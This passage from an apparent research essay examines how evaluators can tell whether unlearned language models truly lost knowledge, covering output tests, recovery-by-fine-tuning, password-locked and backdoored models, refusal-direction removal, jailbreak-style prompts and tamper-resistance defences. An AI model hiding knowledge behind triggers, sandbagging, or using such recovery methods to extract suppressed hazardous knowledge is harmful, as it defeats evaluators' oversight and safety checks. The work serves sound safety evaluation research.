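Mahran shows only that such an imitator is possible. Building one may be very hard, since it needs an accurate model of how its target behaves and the ability to compute the target's replies. The proof also assumes that the model carries nothing over from one question to the next. An imitator that gets its target slightly wrong will behave differently from it, but the evaluator could still mistake it for some other honest model.

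The model that reveals Valparaíso on the 401st question doesn't behave like the untaught model, so the evaluator was wrong to pass it, even by the output standard. The perfect imitator does meet that standard, so someone who judges by outputs can say that the test gave the right result and that the fact is gone in the only sense they meant. The imitator's pass is misleading only if the developer was making a claim about the weights.

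If one model copies another's outputs exactly, harder questions can't tell them apart. If the copy is inexact, seeing more of the output can help. An evaluator who reads only the text sees "Bergen" from both models, but one who also sees probabilities might notice that one model gives Valparaíso 2% and the other 0.01%. A second evaluator helps only if they can make distinctions the first can't, so ten people who read the same text in the same way may add very little.

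Mahran treats a model as a new agent once it has been fine-tuned or had noise added to its weights, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues in which noise raised the scores of models that were underperforming on purpose, presumably because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability.

### Does ordinary unlearning produce such models?

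Someone who relies on output tests can object that this proves only that such models could exist. Srivastava accepts that the proofs concern worst cases and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way, and Mahran concedes something similar. In Godinot and colleagues' terms, the objection is that *H* should contain only the models that real unlearning methods produce.

The objection is fair when the developer is honest, but less so when the developer wants to pass the test and controls the training. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) fine-tuned language models with over a billion parameters so that one prompt produced a secret text word for word, and standard audits did not detect it. Many such audits measure the probability a model assigns to a text in its original context, but a model can assign the text a low probability there and still reproduce it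 in another context. Che and colleagues also prove that such an audit can flag a text that nobody could extract. They conclude that a claim about what a model has forgotten must name the measure used.

This method requires control of the training run, which a dishonest developer, a fine-tuning service or a compromised supplier might have. Someone who can only slip documents into another company's training data couldn't use it. So the result should worry a regulator more than a developer checking their own work.

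An unlearned model can retain knowledge that a test misses, even when nobody meant to deceive the evaluator. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned some of their training pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they altered the forgotten pictures too slightly for a person to notice. For over 7% of these pictures, the unlearned model still recognised altered versions that a retrained model got wrong. An evaluator who used only the original pictures would have missed this.

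Hsu and colleagues also argue that such disagreements are inevitable when inputs have many dimensions, as pictures do. Their theorem is weaker than that claim, and the measurements are better evidence. The theorem gives a lower bound of roughly 2*δ* / (1 − e^(−*ε*)) on the probability of a disagreement at or near a given input, where *ε* and *δ* come from the formal definition of unlearning. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01 the bound is about 21%, and with *δ* = 0 it is zero. The theorem also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which seems a strong assumption for models that are supposed to be nearly indistinguishable.

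Among language models, the closest known case to a perfect imitator is a student that Lee and colleagues distilled, starting from bilingual weights. It showed almost no sign of knowing Korean until they fine-tuned it. Ordinary training to match a model that didn't know Korean produced this behavior, without anyone designing the student to deceive.

Ordinary training can produce a model that passes a broad output test and keeps much of what it learned. There is less evidence that unlearning done in good faith produces models that pass a broad test with new questions and then reveal the facts to users. A fairly modest extension of the test would catch the known failures of that kind, such as revealing a fact when the question is paraphrased or written in a different script.

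### Suppression that has to generalise

If the test questions are secret, a developer who only wants to hide a fact can't do so by blocking a list of phrasings. A model that reveals the fact on one question in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random questions. The suppression therefore has to cover almost every way of asking, which might seem to amount to removal.

The control models give this some support. Yang and Yeung's fourth model covered new phrasings as well as familiar ones. It failed the screen in most cases because of side effects elsewhere, but passed in ten with all its knowledge intact. Deeb and Roger's experiment with random birthdays is clearer evidence, because the model mostly stopped giving the chosen birthdays while its earlier layers still held them. A model may be able to recognise a subject however someone words the question, in which case one general habit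 can block thousands of phrasings.

A test with secret questions therefore puts an upper limit on how often people who ask similar questions will see the fact. A model can meet a very low limit and still hold the fact in its weights.

### When nobody outside has the weights

A company that keeps its weights private may reply that this is enough, because in practice the only knowledge that matters is what customers can get from the model by asking.

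This seems right for knowledge that no query reaches. But evaluators can't distinguish "never" from "very rarely" by testing, and a popular service gets far more questions than any evaluator can ask. Suppose one in a million questions about a subject makes the model output a dangerous step, and users ask ten million questions about it every day. The model will output the step about ten times a day, yet an evaluator who asked 10,000 random questions about the subject would have only a 1% chance of seeing it. Some users will also deliberately search for a prompt that reveals the step, and whoever finds one can share it.

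A low measured rate of revealing answers is a reasonable basis for a claim about what customers can get from a closed model if the company says what kinds of questions it tried, watches for revealing answers, and blocks the prompts that elicit them. A low rate is not enough if customers can fine-tune the model, because each fine-tuned copy is a new model that the evaluator has not tested.

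## Whether recovered knowledge was in the model all along

Suppose a customer fine-tunes an unlearned model on facts about Halvick's prizes, and the model then correctly gives her birthplace as Valparaíso. The birthplace may have been in the model all along, but the model might also have guessed it, inferred it from texts that the developer chose to keep, or learned it from the customer's own material. To rule out these other explanations, an evaluator needs to know how a model that never learned the fact would answer in the same test. Several prominent studies don't report this.

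### High forget quality and leaked answers

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on TOFU's data about 200 invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods don't change the model's weights. SPUL puts a learned string of numbers in front of each question to steer the model away from the answer, and ICUL adds examples to the prompt, including one that pairs the question with a wrong answer.

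We know without a recovery test that these two models still hold the facts, because their weights haven't changed. Yet on the smallest forget set (40 questions), their forget quality was 0.27 and 0.41, far above TOFU's usual threshold of 0.05. SPUL failed on the middle set (200 questions) with 0.006. ICUL passed that set with 0.088 and failed only on the largest (400 questions). A model can therefore pass TOFU's test on a small forget set while everything it learned is still in its weights.

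The other four methods do change the weights. NPO and SimNPO train the model away from the forget-set answers, AltPO also trains it towards plausible alternatives, and RMU scrambles its internal activity. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had a forget quality above 0.91 on every forget set.

Gupta and colleagues then attacked these four models with the 40 questions in the smallest set. Another language model wrote prompts in eight styles, including claims of an academic purpose, statements that the safety filters were off, and encyclopedia entries to complete. When a prompt failed, the attacking model rewrote it and tried again. A separate model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

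| Model | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

One of the eight prompt styles does little more than ask the model to answer from its training data, yet it succeeded 78–83% of the time. Forget quality compares the probabilities of answers that TOFU's designers wrote in advance and does not measure what the model writes. So part of the gap may come from this difference in measurement rather than from the attacks.

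The attacks worked much less well in other languages. When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages and asked them plainly, only 33 of 1,116 replies (3%) shared enough wording with the correct answer to count as leaks, and none of those 33 were replies to Hindi questions. This seems to conflict with Lizzo and Heck's finding that a model kept facts in Hindi script that it had apparently lost in English. But shared wording is a poor measure if the reply and the correct answer are in different scripts, and there is no figure for how well the model did in these languages before unlearning.

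### What a model that never learned the facts would score

The table has no row for a never-trained reference because Gupta and colleagues didn't attack one. Their 87.5% is for the "unprotected base model", presumably the model after it had learned about the authors but before any unlearning. That figure provides an upper benchmark, but there is no lower one.

The missing reference score could change the conclusion. NPO reduced successful attacks by 14.7 percentage points. That is only about a fifth of the gap between the original model and a never-trained reference if the reference would score 10%, but more than four-fifths of the gap if it would score 70%.

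A model never trained on these authors may be unlikely to reach 70%, but it would probably do better than one might expect. Maini and colleagues found that such a model reproduced about 36% of the wording of the right answers. The scores from Gupta and colleagues' judge correlated closely with a similar measure of shared wording, and a score of only 0.2 counted as a leak. Some answers are also easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues' main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and another reply that counted as a leak was that he is male.

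The judge also made mistakes. A person who checked ten replies without seeing the scores agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. One reply said Al-Kuwaiti's parents were an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave it 0.739, although they are a florist and a game developer. The three checked replies from the RMU model all scored near the threshold, between 0.189 and 0.214. Two of them described the author Nikolai Abilov as an expert on the programming language C#, and one of those two counted as a leak. If many of RMU's replies were like this, its 84.3% is weak evidence of what the model retained.

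Retrying makes such errors more serious. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one in five replies from a model that knows nothing. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Still, guesswork can't explain everything. When asked how Abilov's parents' professions had influenced him, the NPO model reproduced a long TOFU sentence word for word, including the phrase "rich visual imagery and sharp social commentary". The AltPO model correctly said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French prize. The SimNPO model, asked about Abilov's gender, replied that he identifies as LGBTQ+. This matches the answer in TOFU, and because it is an odd reply to the question, it is much better evidence of retention than a sensible one would be. The judge scored it 0.190 and didn't count it. The attacking model had never trained on TOFU, so it couldn't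 have supplied these details.

The models also leaked answers to different questions. Gupta and colleagues compared the four models' scores on 320 combinations of question and prompt style, and the correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. If success depended mainly on which questions are easy to guess, the same questions should have worked against every model.

So at least three of these models retained some of the facts, but the study can't show how many. Microsoft Research's blog post on the results, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), accurately describes a gap between appearing to forget something and resisting its recovery. But its social media title, "AI models told to forget can still be made to remember", implies that the models had retained every recovered answer.

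The missing comparison would be easy to add, since training a reference model on TOFU takes little compute. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), for example, audits 398 unlearned TOFU models and has a reference model trained without the forgotten authors.

### Looking inside unlearned models

In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for hidden knowledge in the internal workings of published models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures.

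In the usual WMDP test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

Anyone who can see a model's probabilities can do this without changing the weights. These 14 models are therefore a problem for the output standard too, because a test based only on chosen letters misses information already in the outputs.

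Here too, the report mentions no comparison with a model that was never trained on the material. A model without the knowledge would, on average, rank the right answer first on a quarter of all questions. But the test used only questions that the original model got right, and it may have got some of them right from clues such as the length of the options. Suppose such clues are enough to answer a third of the selected questions. A model that uses the clues but lacks the knowledge would get that third right, plus a quarter of the rest, for a total of half. A score just above half is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although a score far above half would be hard to explain this way.

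Shone and Dunlap's evidence about what keeps the knowledge out of the models' answers is more convincing. Each neuron in these models adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Some unlearning methods had in effect installed a trigger, so that text about cybersecurity set off neurons that disrupted the rest of the computation. The methods with the lowest scores on the usual test worked this way. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR, the right answer instead seemed to form partway through the model's layers, and layers near the end then suppressed it.

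In models treated with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the internal state in a common direction whenever the model processed a cybersecurity question. When Shone and Dunlap removed this shift, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

This is fairly good evidence that the model retained the knowledge. A single shift applied to every question is unlikely to hold the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so removing it probably didn't add those answers to the model. Some of the improvement may come from the model regaining its ability to make sensible guesses, which the shift would also have disrupted. A reference model never trained on this knowledge would show how much, but guessing alone probably can't reach 72–84%.

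Shone and Dunlap also returned a few dozen neurons, out of about 460,000, to their state before unlearning. In several models, this made some right answers rank first again. This result is harder to interpret, because the restored values come from a model that could produce the answers. In related experiments on 18 facts, deleting a fact usually meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons. Restoring a few dozen might therefore put part of a fact back rather than uncover it. This explanation would be much less plausible if restoring the same few dozen neurons brought back hundreds of unrelated answers.

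Looking inside a model doesn't remove the need for a reference. For example, *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) tries to make image classifiers forget a whole category of pictures. It finds the units that respond most strongly to those pictures and weakens the connections into and out of them, for up to 20 rounds. When all those pictures were available to it, the classifiers never output the forgotten category, and their accuracy on the other categories stayed within 1.15 percentage points of a retrained classifier's.

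But Muizz and colleagues found that, by their measure of distance from the retrained network, blocking the output for the forgotten category came as close as any unlearning method did. They also found that no method, including their own, removed the category from the features that the network passes to its final layer.

This doesn't show how much of the category a network should have lost. A network retrained without any pictures of horses might still group them together, using features it learned from deer and dogs. If it does, and an evaluator finds the same grouping in the features of an unlearned network, that grouping could have come from the pictures the developer kept.

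### Knowledge that returns only with training

In some models neither prompts nor small changes bring the knowledge back, but further training does. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied this in two open models with six and seven billion parameters, using texts such as scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics problems. They sort the results by whether unlearning also damaged the model's other abilities and whether relearning restored what it had lost. Let *E* be the model's score on the forget set. Forgetting is *reversible* if

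*E*(original model) − *E*(relearned model) ≈ 0,

and irreversible if a large difference remains.

In their first experiments, Xu and colleagues had each model unlearn one collection of texts and then trained it once on the whole forget set. With one version of gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. Relearning brought it back to about 77%.

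Xu and colleagues then gave models up to 100 deletion requests in a row, which often made the models do badly on everything. Relearning recovered the forgotten material from these models, but adversarial prompts, example answers in the prompt and quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) all failed. Their explanation is that methods which barely change the weights can't repair damaged internal representations. An evaluator who had tried only prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

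This is a good reason to include further training in a recovery test. It is less clear that it shows the knowledge was there all along, because the definition of reversible forgetting doesn't include a comparison with a model never trained on the forget set. If the untaught model in the Halvick example reached the original model's score after training on the forget set, it would count as having reversibly forgotten something it never knew. Some of what returns may also be a general ability to predict abstracts and code, which a model could have learned without any of the deleted texts.

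Accuracy on the retained texts gives better evidence. Plain gradient ascent lowered it too, from 65.5% to between 49.5% and 54%, but after training on the forget set it was back to about 65% in most runs. The forget set didn't contain the retained texts, so the training couldn't have supplied anything specific to them. It probably reversed some general damage and brought back abilities that were still in the weights. The same may be true of the forgotten material, but there the training data contained the answers, so it's hard to tell whether the model recovered them or learned them again.

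Xu and colleagues also tried relearning with retained texts from the same field and with unrelated texts. Both restored the model more slowly than the forget set did. We would expect this order whether or not the knowledge was still there. If it had survived, closely related training would uncover it fastest, and if it hadn't, only the forget set could teach it again. The recovery with unrelated texts is better evidence that the knowledge survived, because those texts contained little or nothing about the deleted material.

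### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, so the model may be relearning old knowledge during a test meant to uncover it. They also show that results vary greatly between tasks, which makes it risky to generalise from any single test. The attacks on the TOFU models illustrate this variation. The AltPO model revealed the answer in 90% of attacks that claimed authority, but in only 45% of those that used multiple choice.

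Some information theory makes the first objection precise. Let *W* be the weights of the unlearned model, *Y* the right answers and *A* the answers that the model gives at the end of the test. Let *D* be everything that the evaluator adds along the way, including prompts, training texts and any numbers copied from another model. Processing can't create information, so

*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*, *D*; *Y*) = *I*(*D*; *Y*) + *I*(*W*; *Y* | *D*).

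Rearranging gives

*I*(*W*; *Y* | *D*) ≥ *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*D*; *Y*).

The left side is the information that the weights give someone who already has the test material, as an attacker does. It is at least as large as the information that came out of the test minus the information the evaluator put in.

The held-out set in Deeb and Roger's experiments has 157 questions. If each question has four equally likely options, it takes two bits to specify the correct one. If the model ends up choosing correctly 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, its answers provide about 0.64 bits of information about the correct option per question, or roughly 100 bits in total.

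If the evaluator trained the model only on unrelated facts, *I*(*D*; *Y*) is zero, and all 100 bits must have come from the weights. If the evaluator trained it on the answers themselves, *I*(*D*; *Y*) is 314 bits and the lower bound is negative, so even a high final score is not evidence of retention. Only the speed of relearning could still be informative, if it is compared with that of a never-trained reference.

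Many cases fall in between. An evaluator who trains a model on ten of 400 connected facts adds a little information about the other 390, and the fewer facts they use, the less added information they need to subtract. Using the same format for the training and test questions doesn't cause this problem, because the format contains no information about the answers.

The inequality covers only the information that the test adds. It doesn't distinguish between information the weights got from the forget set and information they got from texts the developer meant to keep. Even in a perfect held-out test, a model could give al-Kuwaiti's birthplace correctly because it can infer it from his name. Using held-out facts rules out the test as the source of an answer, and comparing the model with one never trained on the forget set rules out guessing and the retained texts. An evaluator usually needs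 both to conclude that an answer survived unlearning, unless nobody could guess the facts.

### The Harry Potter-shaped hole

One objection to Deeb and Roger's test is that a model could fail it even after losing the knowledge. Suppose someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model and left the rest of its knowledge intact. The remaining knowledge might still closely constrain what the missing facts could be. After fine-tuning on a small amount of Harry Potter text, the model might quickly get facts right that weren't in that text. The test result would then wrongly indicate that the knowledge was still in the model before fine-tuning.

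The reply is that such a hole may offer little protection. If fine-tuning easily turns it back into knowledge of Harry Potter, people who want to misuse the model may be able to extract that knowledge too, and a misaligned model might notice the hole and use it to work out the answers. The protection depends largely on how the hole was made. For instance, if someone had replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, an attacker could notice the pattern and reverse the answers.

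I think the objection combines two kinds of missing knowledge. One kind can be inferred from what remains in the model. Suppose a developer removes the word "Valparaíso" from everything a model has stored about Halvick, but the weights still encode that she was born in the Chilean port where Pablo Neruda had a house called La Sebastiana. If the weights also encode where that house is, the model can infer the city. The weights still contain the information, even though no part of them directly links Halvick to Valparaíso.

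In the other kind of hole, the model has a place for the fact but no information about what the fact is. It might know that Halvick is a person with a birthplace, and strongly connect her name to whatever it next reads about her. It would then learn "Valparaíso" unusually fast when told, but training on her prizes wouldn't recover the city.

Held-out facts can separate these cases when they are independent of the training facts.

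| What is left in the unlearned weights | After training on the tested facts | After training on independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, or enough to determine them | May learn faster than the reference | Can beat the reference on held-out facts |
| Only a place where the facts would fit | May learn faster than the reference | Scores like the reference |
| No useful trace | Learns about as fast as the reference | Scores like the reference |

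An evaluator who measures only relearning speed can't distinguish the first two rows. A model in the second row has a low recovery-cost ratio if the attacker trains it on the whole forget set, although the attacker can't learn anything new from it.

The facts in a novel aren't independent, however. Someone who reads half of a Harry Potter book can guess a fair amount about the other half, and the same is true of a textbook on virology. Deeb and Roger avoided this by choosing facts such as the dates of unrelated events. For connected knowledge, an evaluator can give the unlearned model and a never-trained reference the same partial text, *T*, and compare their accuracy on the missing part, *V*:

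excess recovery = accuracy on *V* (unlearned model after *T*) − accuracy on *V* (reference after *T*).

Suppose the unlearned model scores 60% on the second half after training on the first, and the reference scores 35%. Both had the same chance to infer answers from the text, so something in the unlearned model's weights probably accounts for the extra 25 points. It could be the facts themselves, or a structure that makes them much easier to infer from the first half. The test can't distinguish between these, but in either case the attacker gets answers that the text alone wouldn't have provided.

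If the two models score the same, fast recovery isn't evidence that unlearning failed. Fast recovery may still be a reason not to release the unlearned model, if the knowledge both models can reconstruct is dangerous.

The idea that the knowledge was really gone is a poor explanation for the strongest existing results. Deeb and Roger's models recovered dates that couldn't be inferred from the facts used to retrain them, and O'Brien and colleagues' suppressed model regained its knowledge after training on unrelated Wikipedia text. Since the training data didn't supply this knowledge, the models must already have contained it.

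### Attempts that recovered nothing

Some attempts at recovery fail. After Deeb and Roger corrected their random birthdays, they could no longer recover the birthdays from two of the three unlearned models. Xu and colleagues also report one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, describes a more specific failure. It tested whether unlearned models still contain the answers to WMDP's biology questions but suppress them through the same mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests. In many models, a single direction in the internal activity controls refusal, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests. If the same mechanism were suppressing the biology answers, removing the direction should have brought them back.

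Removing the direction didn't help in ILU-RMU, a model treated with a variant of RMU. The 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of more than 1.4 percentage points. Removing control directions, including a random one, didn't help either.

This was the only unlearned model on which the experiment could work properly. For ordinary RMU, removing the direction reduced refusals only partly. A model trained to give "I don't know" answers no longer refused any harmful requests, although the original Llama refused 98% of them, so there was no refusal left to remove. The models treated with NPO and two other methods were too damaged to interpret. If the biology scores of any of these models had stayed low, it would have meant very little, because nobody could confirm that the intervention had worked.

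Even for ILU-RMU, the result rules out only refusal as the reason for its low biology score. Shone and Dunlap removed a different direction from the K-FADE and CUT models, a shift they found by looking at how unlearning had changed the model's response to the forgotten subject. ILU-RMU might have a similar shift, and removing the refusal direction wouldn't reveal it.

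## Whether a high recovery cost shows that the knowledge is gone

If someone trains a model for 10,000 steps and it still doesn't give Halvick's birthplace, they have learned that one method failed. Recovery cost is defined by the cheapest method that works, so

*C*(*M*) ≤ the lowest cost among the attempts that have succeeded on model *M*.

A successful recovery attempt puts an upper limit on the cost of recovery. Evaluators who report that a model "resists" recovery are usually reporting failed attempts, which put no lower limit on that cost.

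### The same models at different learning rates

Small choices by the attacker can completely change the result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to bring back WMDP's biology answers and counted the steps each one needed to score above 60%, up to a limit of about 510. They repeated this at several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. Most of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B treated with published defences, and one was a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data.

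| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no unlearning | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | Over 510 (reached 56%) | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Over 510 (reached 47%) | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | Over 510 (reached 51%) | 40 |
| TAR | 29% | Over 510 (reached 31%) | 66 |
| Trained on filtered data | 41% | Over 510 (reached 48%) | 126 |

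An evaluator who tried only the lowest learning rate would have found the TAR model barely better than guessing after 510 steps, and might have concluded that its knowledge of biology was gone. At the best learning rate, the model recovered that knowledge in 66 steps. Rosati and colleagues report that none of the ten earlier defences they tested withstood ordinary fine-tuning once they varied the learning rate.

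The filtered model in the last row had much less biology to recover, yet it reached 60% in 126 steps, so the test must partly measure new learning. Even the untreated Llama started below the 60% target. The filtered model is also a different network, which Rosati and colleagues could train only at the two highest learning rates, so it is a rough baseline for the others. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their filtered models resisted recovery for about 10,000 steps on a different test. Both results can be correct, because the measured recovery cost of a filtered model depends on the test.

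### Why nobody can prove a minimum

Proving a minimum recovery cost requires an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented. A list of failed attempts can't do this, just as a list of harmless answers can't rule out a harmful one. Someone could in principle build a model that resists every method on the list but reveals the knowledge under another.

The mathematics of training offers less help than one might hope. For smooth convex problems, a well-known method due to Nesterov gets within *ε* of the lowest possible loss after

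√(2*L* · *d*² / *ε*) − 1

steps, where *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and *L* measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change. But this is the number of steps that is enough. For the hardest problems of this kind, no method that uses only slopes can do much better, but a particular network may be far from the hardest case. Large networks aren't convex anyway, and an attacker can use other kinds of method or alter the model before training it.

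Rosati and colleagues used this theory to build a defence called SpecDef, which makes *L* very large without changing the model's outputs. If *L* grows 10,000-fold, the formula gives about 100 times as many steps, but in practice the training usually breaks down. They applied SpecDef to the ELM model, which without it had recovered in 20 to 120 steps. At high settings, every run at all five learning rates broke the model and left its score near 20%. Three other training algorithms also failed when the settings were high enough. Before any attack, SpecDef had changed the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks by no more than about one point.

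SpecDef removed none of this model's knowledge of biology, since it only rewrites the same function in a form that is hard to train, but a recovery test would suggest that the knowledge is gone. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, using resources that grow in proportion to the model's size. The defender can't easily prevent this by strengthening the defence, because squaring its strength only about doubles the required enlargement. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training.

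Training the model on an unrelated subject, such as cookery, would detect SpecDef, which slows training on every subject. A model that merely lacks biology should learn cookery at the normal speed. If the model can't learn cookery either, its failure to learn biology is no evidence that its knowledge of biology is gone. This check would miss a defence that targets particular subjects, which Rosati and colleagues mention as a possibility for later work.

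### What one training run can undo

Both questions and recovery attempts can miss hidden knowledge, but a recovery attempt tests for far more of it. One training run can remove whatever is suppressing hundreds of facts, while a question tests only one wording of one fact.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest why this works so well. They think ordinary unlearning adds a single mechanism, an "inhibitor", that suppresses the whole forget set, so training on a few of the facts disables it and the others return too. They reproduced the effect in two tiny models. In the first, a classifier unlearned two groups of points, A and B, and its accuracy on A fell to 2%. Retraining it on B alone raised its accuracy on A to 93%. The second was a one-layer transformer that predicted sequences of three symbols. Unlearning lowered its accuracy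 on one part of the task from 91% to 33%, and retraining on another part raised it to 76%.

Training also automates much of the search that prompt writers have to do by hand. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, trying five learning rates was enough to defeat ten defences.

So a failed attempt to recover knowledge is better evidence that it is gone than a model's failure to answer a question, provided the developer did nothing to make the model resist training. Deeb and Roger could not recover the corrected birthdays from two of their three unlearned models. This is the stronger kind of evidence, since neither of the unlearning methods used on those two models was designed to block retraining.

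### A fact behind a password

Suppose a developer makes a model that says Halvick was born in Bergen unless the prompt contains a secret password, in which case it gives the correct answer, Valparaíso. If fine-tuning on other facts makes the model give the correct answer without the password, the recovery test has detected the hidden knowledge. But if it still answers Bergen after fine-tuning, an evaluator who relies on the test will certify that the fact is gone, even though the developer can retrieve it with one prompt.

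Recovery tests are informative today partly because attempts to make models resist fine-tuning keep failing. If one succeeded, a failed recovery would be much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, even for models with no password, because nobody could distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that retains it but resists fine-tuning.

The definitions based on information handle the password differently. Take Deeb and Roger's 157 held-out questions again, whose answers amount to 314 bits. Let *W* be the weights, *Y* the answers and *K* a random password that has nothing to do with the answers. If the weights and the password together determine every answer, then

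*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*K*),

where *H* is the number of bits needed to specify something. A password of 20 random letters and digits has about 119 bits, so at least 195 bits about the answers remain in the weights for an observer with unlimited computing power. By that standard the model fails, as it should.

Even this standard can give the wrong result if the password is longer. A perfect cipher with a random key as long as the answers could reduce *I*(*W*; *Y*) to zero. No one could then learn anything about the answers from the weights alone, however much computing power they had, but anyone with the key could still recover all of them. Detecting this requires measuring the information available to someone with the key, *I*(*W*; *Y* | *K*), which is the full 314 bits.

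| Measure, with the 20-character password | Someone without it | Someone with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | At least 195 bits | 314 bits |
| Usable information | About 0 bits | 314 bits |
| Recovery cost | As high as for a model that never learned the facts, if the lock holds | One prompt per question |

Usable information and recovery cost both depend on the observer, so neither has a single value for this model. That seems right, because we wouldn't say a company had deleted a customer's file if it had encrypted the file and kept the key. Likewise, outsiders might be unable to recover the fact from this model, but it would be false to claim that the fact is gone. The difference also matters to outsiders because the password could leak. If the weights were already public, the leak would make the fact recoverable from every copy at once.

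An evaluator also cannot count on finding such a mechanism by inspecting the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can hide behavior in it that no efficient observer can detect without the key. For some simple kinds of network, this holds even when the observer has full access to the weights. If a lock is hidden this well, the developer's training records might be the only evidence of it.

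### When developers train against the test

A developer who uses a recovery test as a target can produce a model that passes the test but keeps its knowledge, even without a password or any intention to deceive.

Relearning convergence delay adds up a model's excess error while it relearns, and it gives sensible results for methods that nobody designed to raise it. In one experiment on image classifiers, Tran and Woo added up the error over 100 passes through the forgotten pictures. A network retrained without those pictures relearned most slowly, as one would hope. It scored 44.91, which means that it got about 45% of them wrong on average during relearning. A network trained on random labels for the forgotten pictures scored 30.82. SCRUB, another unlearning method, scored 8.37, and continuing to train on the retained pictures scored 4.32.

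But a developer who maximises the delay has no reason to stop at the retrained network's score, and any delay beyond that score can't come from missing knowledge. Tran and Woo acknowledge that their method works less well against relearning with the Adam algorithm. They designed it for plain gradient descent, which they say isn't commonly used to train modern networks.

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, the unlearning method NPO leaves a language model in a narrow dip in the loss, so a small change to the weights can undo the unlearning. One proposed remedy trains the model against the worst small change an attacker could make. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, the fastest recovery took 43 steps with this remedy and 40 without it. The remedy protects against changes up to a certain size, and fine-tuning can presumably make larger ones.

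TAR goes further and trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to prove robust under the red-teaming the paper considered. That claim covered only particular attacks, and it may well have been true of them. The 66 steps in Rosati and colleagues' table are still two or three times the number for most other defences, so TAR seems to have made recovery somewhat harder. But the original result doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly criticises this whole family of methods for training against only a narrow class of attacks.

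Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured the problem directly, though for refusals and not for unlearned knowledge. They score a model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 after an attack. They first tuned the settings of a defence called Booster against a weak attack that used only 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. On one model, Qwen3-8B, this lowered the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. They then attacked the tuned defences at full strength, searching again for the best settings. Every version of Booster and TAR they tried, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82, so the low score after the weak attack was misleading.

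A defence can also appear to work because it has damaged the model. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers, so TAR had considerably reduced the model's general ability.

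Recovery tests are powerful because, if a single inhibitor suppresses all the knowledge, one training run can release it. In Layered Unlearning, Qian and colleagues therefore try to create several inhibitors. They split the forget set into groups A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. The researchers hoped that retraining on C would disable only the last inhibitor and leave A suppressed.

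They tested this on WMDP with Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, using RMU as the underlying method. They retrained the model on one group and measured its accuracy on another, once retraining with multiple-choice questions and once with ordinary texts on the same material. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

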